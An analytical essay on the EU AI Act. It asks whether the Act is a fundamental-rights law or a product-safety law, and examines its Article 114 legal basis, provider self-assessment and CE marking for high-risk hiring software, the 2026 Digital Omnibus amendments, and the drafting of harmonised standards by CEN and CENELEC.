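# Is the EU AI Act a fundamental-rights law or a product-safety law?

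## The Act's aims, legal basis and product-safety design

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the European Union's general law on AI. It covers software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police to identify people, and AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They amended it with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026. Both laws are regulations, which bind companies and public bodies directly.

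One of the Act's declared purposes is to protect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as non-discrimination, privacy, data protection and an effective remedy. Yet its rules for the riskiest permitted systems follow the model of EU product-safety law on goods such as toys and lifts. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that this model was poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. They were writing about the Commission's draft of April 2021.

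They considered some of the draft's provisions sensible, including requirements that differ by risk and a public database of systems, but their overall verdict was harsh. They described the draft as "stitched together from 1980s product safety regulation" and parts of rights, surveillance and consumer law, which they thought worked badly together. They expected standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights to write the rules that would matter in practice, and companies to check their own compliance. The draft gave the people affected no way to complain or sue. They even suspected that it would deregulate more than it regulated.

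### How EU product-safety law works

The New Legislative Framework (NLF) is the EU's common model for product-safety laws. It dates from 1985, when it was called the New Approach, and the EU recast it in 2008. Laws of this type set essential requirements, which are broadly worded demands that products must meet. At the Commission's request, private standards organisations then supply the technical detail in harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the EU's Official Journal has cited, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

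Before a product goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the essential requirements. The manufacturer often does this alone, but for some products a notified body, usually a private certification firm with official authorisation, must take part. The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking, and the product may circulate throughout the EU. Public officials become involved only at this stage, through national market surveillance authorities, which can demand information, impose penalties and order products off the market.

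Suppose a company develops software for ranking job applicants and sells it under its own name. The Act calls this company the provider and an employer that uses the software the deployer (the 2021 draft said "user"). The provider assesses its own software against the essential requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It then affixes the CE marking and may sell the software throughout the EU. An applicant whom the software ranks last neither makes nor buys it, and has no role in this process.

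For medicines, by contrast, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency assesses the drug itself and has to approve it before sale. The NLF is based on the view that the manufacturer should do the checking. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote the 2008 decision, under which the manufacturer, knowing the design and production process in detail, is "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". Over the past two decades, lawmakers have added the post-sale monitoring used in medicines regulation to NLF laws, but not the requirement for approval before sale.

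That judgement is easier to accept for a lift, whose maker knows its cables better than any official could, than for the hiring software. The provider knows the code and the training data, but whether the software puts older applicants at an unlawful disadvantage also depends on who applies, how the employer uses the ranking, and discrimination law.

The Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, raises a related difficulty. Kaminski and Selbst argue in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) that this definition works for physical injuries but much less well for rights, because under EU law the violation of a right doesn't normally depend on how much measurable harm followed. The adopted text partly avoids this problem, because some violations count as a "serious incident" without any measurement of the damage. In the amended version reproduced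 on the website Eduverse (*Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*), the definition of that term includes any infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, alongside deaths and disrupted infrastructure.

### What the Act is for, and where the power comes from

Article 1 first states the Act's purpose as making the internal market work better and spreading the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. A "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights follows in a subordinate clause, and support for innovation comes last. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, give more weight to people. Recital 6 names increased human well-being as the ultimate aim, and under recital 8 the rules should be "clear and robust in protecting fundamental rights". These passages matter in practice because the EU's Court of Justice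 interprets legislation in the light of its declared purpose, as Kaminski and Selbst point out. The 2026 amendments did not change these aims.

Kaminski and Selbst suspect that protecting citizens may have been the secondary goal. The word order is weak evidence for that, because the legislators had little choice about it. The EU can legislate only where the member states have given it the power by treaty, and they have given it no general power to legislate for fundamental rights. The Charter binds the EU when it acts but gives it no authority to act. A law on AI in every sector therefore needed another legal basis. The broadest available was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU align national laws for the sake of the internal market.

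Branka Marušić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* traces the conditions for using Article 114 through the case law. In its first *Tobacco Advertising* judgment, the Court accepted that the EU may act against obstacles to trade that do not exist yet, if they are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. In *Inuit II*, it added that the preamble need only describe the general situation and need not name the countries whose rules cause the obstacles. Recital 3 of the Act fits this pattern closely. It states that "certain Member States" have explored national rules on AI and that diverging rules may fragment the market.

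A small part of the Act rests on a second treaty article, Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU legislate on the protection of personal data. In the 2021 draft, it supported the limits on police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification. In the adopted Act, it supports restrictions on three law-enforcement uses of AI: remote biometric identification, categorising people by their biometric data, and risk assessments of individuals. The rules on hiring, schooling and welfare rest on Article 114.

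The treaties explain the Act's market language but not its use of the CE marking. Article 114 requires a link to the internal market but leaves the method open, and the legislators chose the New Legislative Framework (NLF) from a wide range of options. The NLF had obvious attractions because national authorities already existed, many companies knew the procedures, and the EU had decades of practice. But the treaties did not require it, so anyone defending the Act's design has to justify the decision to use it.

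Marušić argues that the Act's market basis need not make rights secondary. In her account, the EU's digital laws remove barriers from an existing market and also build a "common regulated market", in which access depends on conditions set in the public interest, such as non-discrimination and human oversight. On this reading, protecting rights is part of what defines the market, and Article 114 can provide the legal basis for that protection.

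She has reservations of her own. In *Tobacco Advertising* the Court held that Article 114 is the wrong basis when a measure's real purpose is something else and harmonisation is incidental. If rights protection were the core of the Act, a challenger could use that ruling against it. She ends by asking whether Article 114 alone can balance rights and product safety, and takes recital 3's use of Article 16 to mean that it cannot. That seems to read too much into the recital, which invokes Article 16 only "in so far as" the police-related rules on personal data are concerned and casts no doubt on Article 114 as a basis for the rest of the Act.

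Lawmakers evidently share Marušić's broad view of Article 114, though the Court has the last word on it. In 2026 they based the Omnibus on Article 114 alone, yet used it to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. These prohibitions have little to do with the free movement of goods. Lawmakers justified them in the recitals by human dignity, private life and the rights of the child, and listed the relevant Charter articles. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, the date given in the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

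### Which parts follow the product-safety model

The NLF governs the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, and a system can fall under them in two ways. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Second, a system can be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III, where AI can do serious harm without being part of a physical product. The draft listed eight such areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Most of the worry about fundamental rights concerns these uses, to which the NLF has been applied least.

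The rest of the Act works differently. Prohibitions ban a practice outright, leaving nothing to assess or mark. Transparency duties require, for instance, that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, got a separate chapter after the release of ChatGPT interrupted the negotiations. Kaminski and Selbst note that conformity assessment does not apply to these models. The Commission's AI Office supervises them instead of national authorities. Data protection regulators had complained that the draft ignored the people affected, and the legislators responded with two more additions outside the NLF pattern, an impact assessment by some deployers and a right to an explanation.

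| Part of the Act | Follows the NLF? | 2021 draft | Adopted Act (2024) | 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, product route | Yes | AI in products under listed safety laws | Kept | Machinery moves to its own sectoral law; narrower definition of "safety component" |
| High-risk systems, use route | Yes | Eight areas of use | Kept, with an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk | Simpler registration for exempted systems |
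| Prohibitions | No | Four practices | Longer list | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| Transparency duties | No | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deep fakes | Adds machine-readable marking of synthetic content | Four-month transition for marking by systems already on the market |
| General-purpose models | No | No separate rules | Separate chapter under the AI Office | AI Office also supervises more systems built on such models |

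Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already noticed this split in the draft and complained that the enforcement provisions did not account for it. Only the high-risk title followed the NLF, but the draft also made market surveillance authorities responsible for enforcing the prohibitions and transparency duties. Bodies used to inspecting products would have to look for synthetic content on social networks and examine how welfare offices use algorithms. The Commission had estimated that enforcing the whole law would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff per member state, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called dangerously optimistic. Under the adopted Act, national authorities do not have to supervise general-purpose models, but the wider mismatch remains. Some governments have reduced it by appointing their data protection authority as a market surveillance authority.

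In 2026 the product route moved closer to ordinary product law. For machinery, most of the Act no longer applies directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. These will go in an annex of essential *health and safety* requirements, and how much of the Act's protection of rights they retain will depend on the Commission's drafting. For other regulated products, the Commission may switch off particular duties where the sectoral law gives equivalent or higher protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights".

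### Room for stricter national law

A law that removes barriers to trade can also remove national protections. Where the EU has fully harmonised a field, member states must set aside conflicting national rules and admit compliant products. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that the draft would have this effect on a very large scale, because its duties fell mainly on high-risk systems while its stated scope covered the marketing and use of all AI systems. It defined AI broadly enough to include logic-based and statistical software. NLF laws do not normally displace national rules in areas where they impose no requirements. Under the draft, a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on sale would have needed one of the narrow exceptions in Article 114 and the Commission's approval, even for systems on which the draft imposed no duties.

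They found it unclear how far member states could regulate the use of AI, as distinct from its sale. A recital stated the aim of preventing national restrictions on use "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". States also could not simply treat the draft as a minimum standard and add stricter rules, since the Court does not permit general minimum harmonisation under Article 114. In *Philip Morris*, tobacco companies challenged a directive on that ground. The Court upheld it, finding that it harmonised only some aspects of packaging and left states free to regulate the others, but that directive said so expressly, and the AI draft had hardly any such wording. The draft preserved other national duties for users of high-risk systems but had no equivalent provision for everyone else, so even existing French rules on the transparency of public-sector algorithms looked uncertain.

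Even if the Act had harmonised national law only partially, companies could still have challenged national restrictions on the use of AI under the EU's free-movement rules, which the Court of Justice had applied against trade unions' collective action in *Viking* and *Laval*. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted a "cliff edge", with detailed rules for high-risk systems, practically none for other systems, and member states unable to fill the gap.

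The adopted text keeps the sentence in recital 1 about preventing national restrictions, but its definition of AI is narrower. Under recital 12, the definition should leave out software that only executes rules written by people, so national law is excluded from a smaller field. For workers, the legislators also gave the explicit authorisation that recital 1 calls for. Article 2(11), which the amended text retains, allows member states to keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same. A government could, for example, require the consent of staff representatives before an employer introduces performance-scoring software. It could not rely on this clause to ban the sale of the software, since the clause concerns use by employers. Under recital 9, the Act should not affect the right to strike or to bargain collectively,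 though national labour law must still comply with EU law, including the rules on free movement.

Protection for national laws is weaker outside the workplace. Recital 9 also preserves national laws that limit the use of AI if they fall outside the Act's scope or pursue "legitimate public interest objectives other than those pursued by this Regulation". Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, in so far as they are not specific to AI. Suppose a country required landlords who use AI to rank prospective tenants to test the software for ethnic bias. That law would be specific to AI and would share the Act's objective of protecting people from discrimination. Under the recital's wording, it would probably not qualify, whereas a general ban on discrimination in housing would be much safer. The stronger the case for calling the Act a fundamental-rights law, the harder it is for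 a member state to argue that its own rights legislation pursues a different objective.

The Court might still follow *Philip Morris* and hold that the Act harmonises only what it regulates. Article 1 gives some support for this reading, since it refers to transparency rules for "certain" AI systems and specific requirements for high-risk ones. The 2021 warning has therefore lost most of its force for workers but still has considerable force for tenants, consumers and benefit claimants. The Omnibus does little for these groups. It preserves national criminal law and remedies alongside the new prohibitions on sexual material, but it has no general clause like the one for workers, and it postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A government that wants to protect people from AI-driven decisions in the meantime must legislate without knowing whether its law would survive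 a challenge.

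## Self-assessment and the CE marking

Suppose a company with sixty employees built the hiring software and trained it on its customers' past hiring decisions. In the company's own tests, the software shortlists 10% of applicants under fifty but 8% of equally qualified applicants over fifty. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will apply to hiring software from December 2027, the company itself must decide whether that gap is tolerable before it sells the software in the EU, and no outsider has to see the test results before the first sale.

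### Is the software high-risk?

Employment is one of the areas listed in Annex III, and the 2021 draft treated every listed use as high-risk. The legislators later added an exemption, Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a web page with the 2024 text, an exempt system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

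The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their likely performance at work. Ranking applicants is a form of profiling. The Commission's draft guidelines count tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Leaving the final decision to a recruiter would not help the company either. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool can still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

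The exemption matters more for related products, such as a program that only converts CVs into a common format. The provider alone decides whether the program qualifies. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists what the provider must write down, including which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. National authorities can ask for this assessment, and the provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration but removed the list of countries where the system is on sale and the summary of the provider's reasons, so the public will be able to see which condition a provider relies on but not why.

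The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes clear that classification also depends on the purpose the provider specifies. A vendor could therefore sell general document-analysis software without mentioning hiring. An employer that turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider under Article 25 and take over the provider's duties. The Omnibus obliges the original vendor to help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless the vendor has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor can easily add such a disclaimer, and the employer is then responsible for software it may be unable to examine.

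### Risk management, data and documentation

The company must next set up a risk management system and maintain it for as long as the software is in use. Under this system, the company identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them and tests the result. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. Since the company, as the provider, runs the process, it makes that judgment. Neither the draft nor the adopted Act sets a threshold for discrimination. The company could retrain the software to close the age gap, perhaps making it less accurate, or it could record a gap of two percentage points as acceptable.

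The rules on data are more specific. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", though Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that, under a recital, data only had to be sufficiently so for the system's purpose. The adopted article itself requires data to meet these criteria only "to the best extent possible". It is stricter than the draft on bias. The draft only required providers to examine their data for bias, but they must now also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

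The company can find an age gap from dates of birth. An ethnic gap is harder to find, because few applicants state their ethnicity and data protection law restricts its use. The draft and the 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An employer sees the real applicants and could find a gap that the provider's tests missed, but the new article does not require it to check.

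The results go into the technical documentation, together with the main design choices and the trade-offs behind them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made a table of who would see which information under the draft, and the adopted Act keeps much the same division. Customers receive instructions for use, which cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The public can find those instructions in the EU database. The test reports stay with the provider, which must keep them for ten years and show them to authorities on request. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, use a simplified form for the documentation.

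### Internal control, declaration and CE marking

The Act calls the conformity assessment for hiring software "internal control". Annex VI, which DATUREX's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces, sets out three checks:

- The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing and monitoring, meets the Act's requirements.
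- It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the essential requirements.
- It verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance. It affixes the CE marking, in digital form if the software is supplied digitally, and registers itself and the software in the EU database. The draft required essentially the same steps, and the Omnibus keeps them for Annex III systems.

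A buyer could easily overestimate what the CE marking covers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, under which the marking indicates conformity with the high-risk requirements and with other EU product laws that provide for it. Those laws do not include the EU's directives on discrimination, so a court could find that an employer's use of the software discriminated unlawfully even though the provider had done everything the marking requires.

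If the company later modifies the software substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Changes it planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial, even for a system that continues to learn. The company could document a plan to retrain the software every month on recruiters' choices. Retraining within the documented limits would need no new assessment, so if the age gap slowly widened, the company would have to catch it through its own monitoring.

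### When an outside body takes part

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the draft Act set out detailed rules for notified bodies but almost never required providers to use one. At first, only providers of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would have needed one, and only until harmonised standards existed. The Commission hoped to have those standards before the rules applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that these notified bodies might never be needed.

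The adopted Act keeps this pattern. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of biometric systems may assess themselves, a procedure called "internal control", if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, "common specifications". Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For every other use in Annex III, such as hiring or border control, the provider assesses itself. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

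AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures and found that many examine the product without auditing the organisation behind it. They consider such an audit essential for AI because a system that keeps learning may behave differently after the test. They also noted that the Commission's Omnibus proposal added the audit but dropped the rules on testing the system itself. The final text of Article 43(3) requires both, as well as continued surveillance of the provider's quality management. AI in a medical scanner that needs a notified body will therefore face outside audits and follow-up checks, but hiring software will not.

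The product route also has gaps. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the high-risk rules therefore do not cover AI in the exempt devices, because AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment. The Omnibus did not close this gap.

### Can providers judge risks to rights?

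In Recital 125, the legislators justify relying on self-assessment by citing certifiers' existing experience, which is in product safety, and "the different nature of risks involved". They therefore limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". In other words, certification firms know how to check lifts and scanners but not yet how to check for threats to rights. This doesn't show that software companies are any better at checking for those threats.

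The best evidence on this comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which studied AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, it conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA reported that providers generally knew of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but that many did not consider the wider implications for fundamental rights. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that many of those who develop, sell and use high-risk AI systems "do not know how to systematically assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights".

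Thirty-eight interviews cannot show how common the problem is across the EU. In a presentation of the study, van der Have (2025) notes that the fieldwork took place in 2024, when legislators were only just adopting the Act and companies were unsure what it would require. Some will have learned more since. Still, the finding is a concern because the system depends on providers' judgement. The concern is smallest for the hiring tool, because providers do recognise discrimination as a risk. But a company that tests for an age gap may still never ask whether the software intrudes on applicants' private lives or whether an applicant could contest a ranking.

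Sending every system to a notified body would not be a simple solution, because providers choose and pay these bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that little is known about the bodies' work, partly because the bodies often outsource it. But they also saw a drawback to self-assessment. Certifiers explain rules to companies and tell regulators how the rules work in practice, and this knowledge is not passed on when companies assess themselves.

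Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung returned to the Act's protection of rights in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2024). Jacobs and colleagues cite this paper and the 2021 article in a literature review, and report that scholars particularly object to leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers. This objection is broader than the complaint about self-assessment because it also applies to paid certifiers. The Omnibus addresses it for one small group of systems, those that need outside assessment and are supervised by the Commission's AI Office. The Commission entrusts the assessment of these systems to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, although the provider still pays the fee.

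Jacobs and colleagues want more outside auditing and surveillance. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees certifiers, so the conclusion suits their profession. But their technical argument, which doesn't depend on their employer, is that internal control requires only a one-time check of the provider's quality management, and a learning system can drift afterwards.

### Is a right something that can be made safe enough?

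The deeper objection concerns what the assessment measures, and a better assessor would not settle it. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores their structural differences. They trace the difficulties to three themes: the law's struggle to keep pace with technology, the way regulators view a problem, and the influence of existing institutions. In an earlier working paper on the draft, they also wrote of "a mismatch between means and ends" (Almada and Petit, 2022).

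The hiring software shows how the two traditions can differ. Product-safety law assesses a type of product in advance and allows some remaining risk. A lift that fails once in many millions of journeys counts as safe, and nobody has to justify that risk to passengers beforehand. EU discrimination law assesses a practice in its setting. If a seemingly neutral ranking puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the ranking serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The justification depends on each employer's reasons, so the same two-point gap could be lawful at one employer and unlawful at another, and the provider cannot settle the question in advance for all its customers.

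Calculating risk from probability and severity can also understate harm that builds up over many decisions. Missing one shortlist is a minor harm, and the software's bias lowers an older applicant's chance of being shortlisted only from 10% to 8% each time. But over twenty applications, if employers decide independently, the chance of never being shortlisted rises from about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20) to about 19%. If all twenty employers use the same software, it will tend to reject the same people each time, and both figures will be higher. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly argued, about the draft's ban on manipulative AI, that harm can build up without any single event serious enough to prove.

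Calculations of this kind do not give a severity score for being passed over because of one's ethnicity. A provider can count lost interviews, but there is no obvious way to measure the insult to a person's dignity.

Risk assessment has a place in rights law. Most Charter rights allow proportionate limits, so courts weigh interests too, and data protection law has required organisations to assess risks to people's rights since 2018. An assessment is a sensible way to discover that the software disadvantages older people. The problem arises when a finding of "acceptable" ends the inquiry. Discrimination law continues to apply after such a finding, but in practice the inquiry may often end there because the rejected applicant does not know there was a gap to challenge.

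Applicants' ignorance is also the best argument for the Act's approach. An applicant sees only their own rejection, while it takes thousands of rankings to see that older people do worse, and usually only the provider or a large employer has those. Even a generous right to sue does little for people who don't know they have been wronged. A duty to look for bias before sale can protect them, and it creates a record that might otherwise never exist. The belief that makers know their products best is also partly justified here, at least for training data and design.

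Market surveillance authorities can use that record later when they order a withdrawal or impose fines. For breaches of the high-risk requirements, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger companies. The draft set higher maximum fines for bad data, at €30 million or 6%, the same as for prohibited practices. How far these powers deter careless providers will depend on how often authorities check the file, because providers using internal control do not send it to them automatically.

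### What applies now

No authority has enforced these high-risk rules, because they do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the legislators postponed the rules through the Omnibus. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

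The Commission's separate AI requirements for machinery must also apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's essential requirements as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the Act.

The date of the hiring software's first sale may matter more than any of the checks. Systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. If the company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged version to private employers without a conformity assessment or a CE marking. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most software changes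 often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which updates the authorities regard as significant.

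## Harmonised standards written by private bodies

The legislators left the detail of the high-risk rules, such as how to test hiring software for differences between age groups, to harmonised standards. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton". Much of the detail will come from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called them "arguably the most important actors in the Draft AI Act", although the draft never mentioned them. The adopted Act makes both permanent members of a forum that advises the Commission. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is also a permanent member, but the forum does not write the standards.

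### How a legal phrase becomes a technical rule

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the legislators signed the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with a version based on the adopted text. The first request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

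Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts usually join through a national standards body and write the text by consensus in working groups. CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national body. The national bodies vote on the final version.

The Commission next assesses whether the standard meets the Act's requirements and the terms of the request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity only after this publication.

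The EU has long used harmonised standards for toys, including one for trampolines and another for children's chemistry sets. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell as saying that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

### What a standard on bias has to settle

Under Article 10, providers must check training data for bias, and the data must be "sufficiently representative". To turn this into a test, someone must choose what to measure, and that choice can affect whether a gap looks serious or trivial. The hiring software shortlists 8% of older applicants and 10% of others, so older applicants are 20% less likely to be shortlisted but only about 2% more likely to be rejected (92% against 90%).

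Someone must also decide how much testing is enough. The company would need about 3,200 applicants in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with the usual 5% significance test. With 500 in each, it would miss the gap about 80% of the time. A standard that required companies to correct "statistically significant" differences, but set no minimum sample, would favour companies that tested on the fewest applicants.

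American federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The software's ratio is exactly four-fifths, so it would just pass. EU discrimination law has no such general limit, and a standards body that introduced one would be making a choice that legislators and judges have so far avoided.

JTC 21 could instead prescribe steps to follow. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step and still leave the harm in place.

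The European Commission's criteria for assessing standards make the choice harder. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, it said that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain tests that verify compliance objectively, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. A fixed limit on the age gap would allow an objective test but would come close to interpreting discrimination law. Without a limit, the provider keeps the discretion that the standard was meant to remove.

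A standard could still help without setting a limit. It could specify the measures, the minimum sample sizes and the groups to compare, and require companies to record the results in the same form. Authorities could then compare one provider's age gap with another's, and they and the courts would still decide what is lawful.

### Voluntary in law, hard to avoid in practice

Providers may interpret the essential requirements themselves instead of following harmonised standards, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that few would. Following a standard is cheaper and legally safer, and the essential requirements are often too vague to apply directly. The draft Act also told providers to take account of relevant harmonised standards in managing risk, even if they chose not to follow them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that standardisation was arguably "where the real rule-making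 in the Draft AI Act will occur".

The adopted Act dropped that reference to standards from the article on risk management, but it still requires providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider that does not apply harmonised standards must also describe its alternative in the technical documentation, so a company with sixty employees would need a good reason not to apply them.

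Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted that the people affected could influence the standards. Consumer organisations already struggled to take part in setting standards for ordinary products. Most groups representing people affected by AI had no experience of standardisation, and some had no organisation at EU level. Even reading a standard usually cost a few hundred euros. The European Parliament, which represents these people politically, had no binding veto over the standards.

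### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others named in colleagues' posts, and found a few more through conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 people (16%) and civil society for 13 (9%).

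The count has limits. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm the membership of everyone who claimed it. It saw no reason to suspect bias in the self-reporting, but consultants gain more than civil servants do from advertising such work on LinkedIn.

The European Commission cites a different result. In a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The detailed results are on a platform closed to the public. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list, these categories would make up only 45% even if they included all 29 people outside its four named groups. Some of the difference may come from self-employed consultants, who could reasonably describe themselves as independent.

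Influence over the standards also depends on who can vote and who has time to take part. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation, but they cannot vote, while national delegations can. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but companies are also strongly represented in the national committees. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry, and in Britain, which still takes part, two of 89 came from civil society. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

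Civil society nevertheless has a larger role than Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius might have expected. The European Commission notes that Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also participates and brings knowledge of discrimination law. EU grants for all standardisation work, not only AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions.

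### May the EU delegate these choices?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft Act might plant a "constitutional bomb" under the New Legislative Framework. They were referring to the *Meroni* doctrine, which comes from two 1958 judgments. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidise scrap metal. The Court of Justice found this unlawful. It held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, but not wide discretion over policy, and that delegated decisions had to face the same legal controls as the institution's own.

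The *Meroni* doctrine permits the delegation of technical tasks but restricts the delegation of broad discretion. Setting how large a sample to test looks like a technical task, while setting how much disadvantage older applicants must tolerate looks much more like policy. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would need to address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices".

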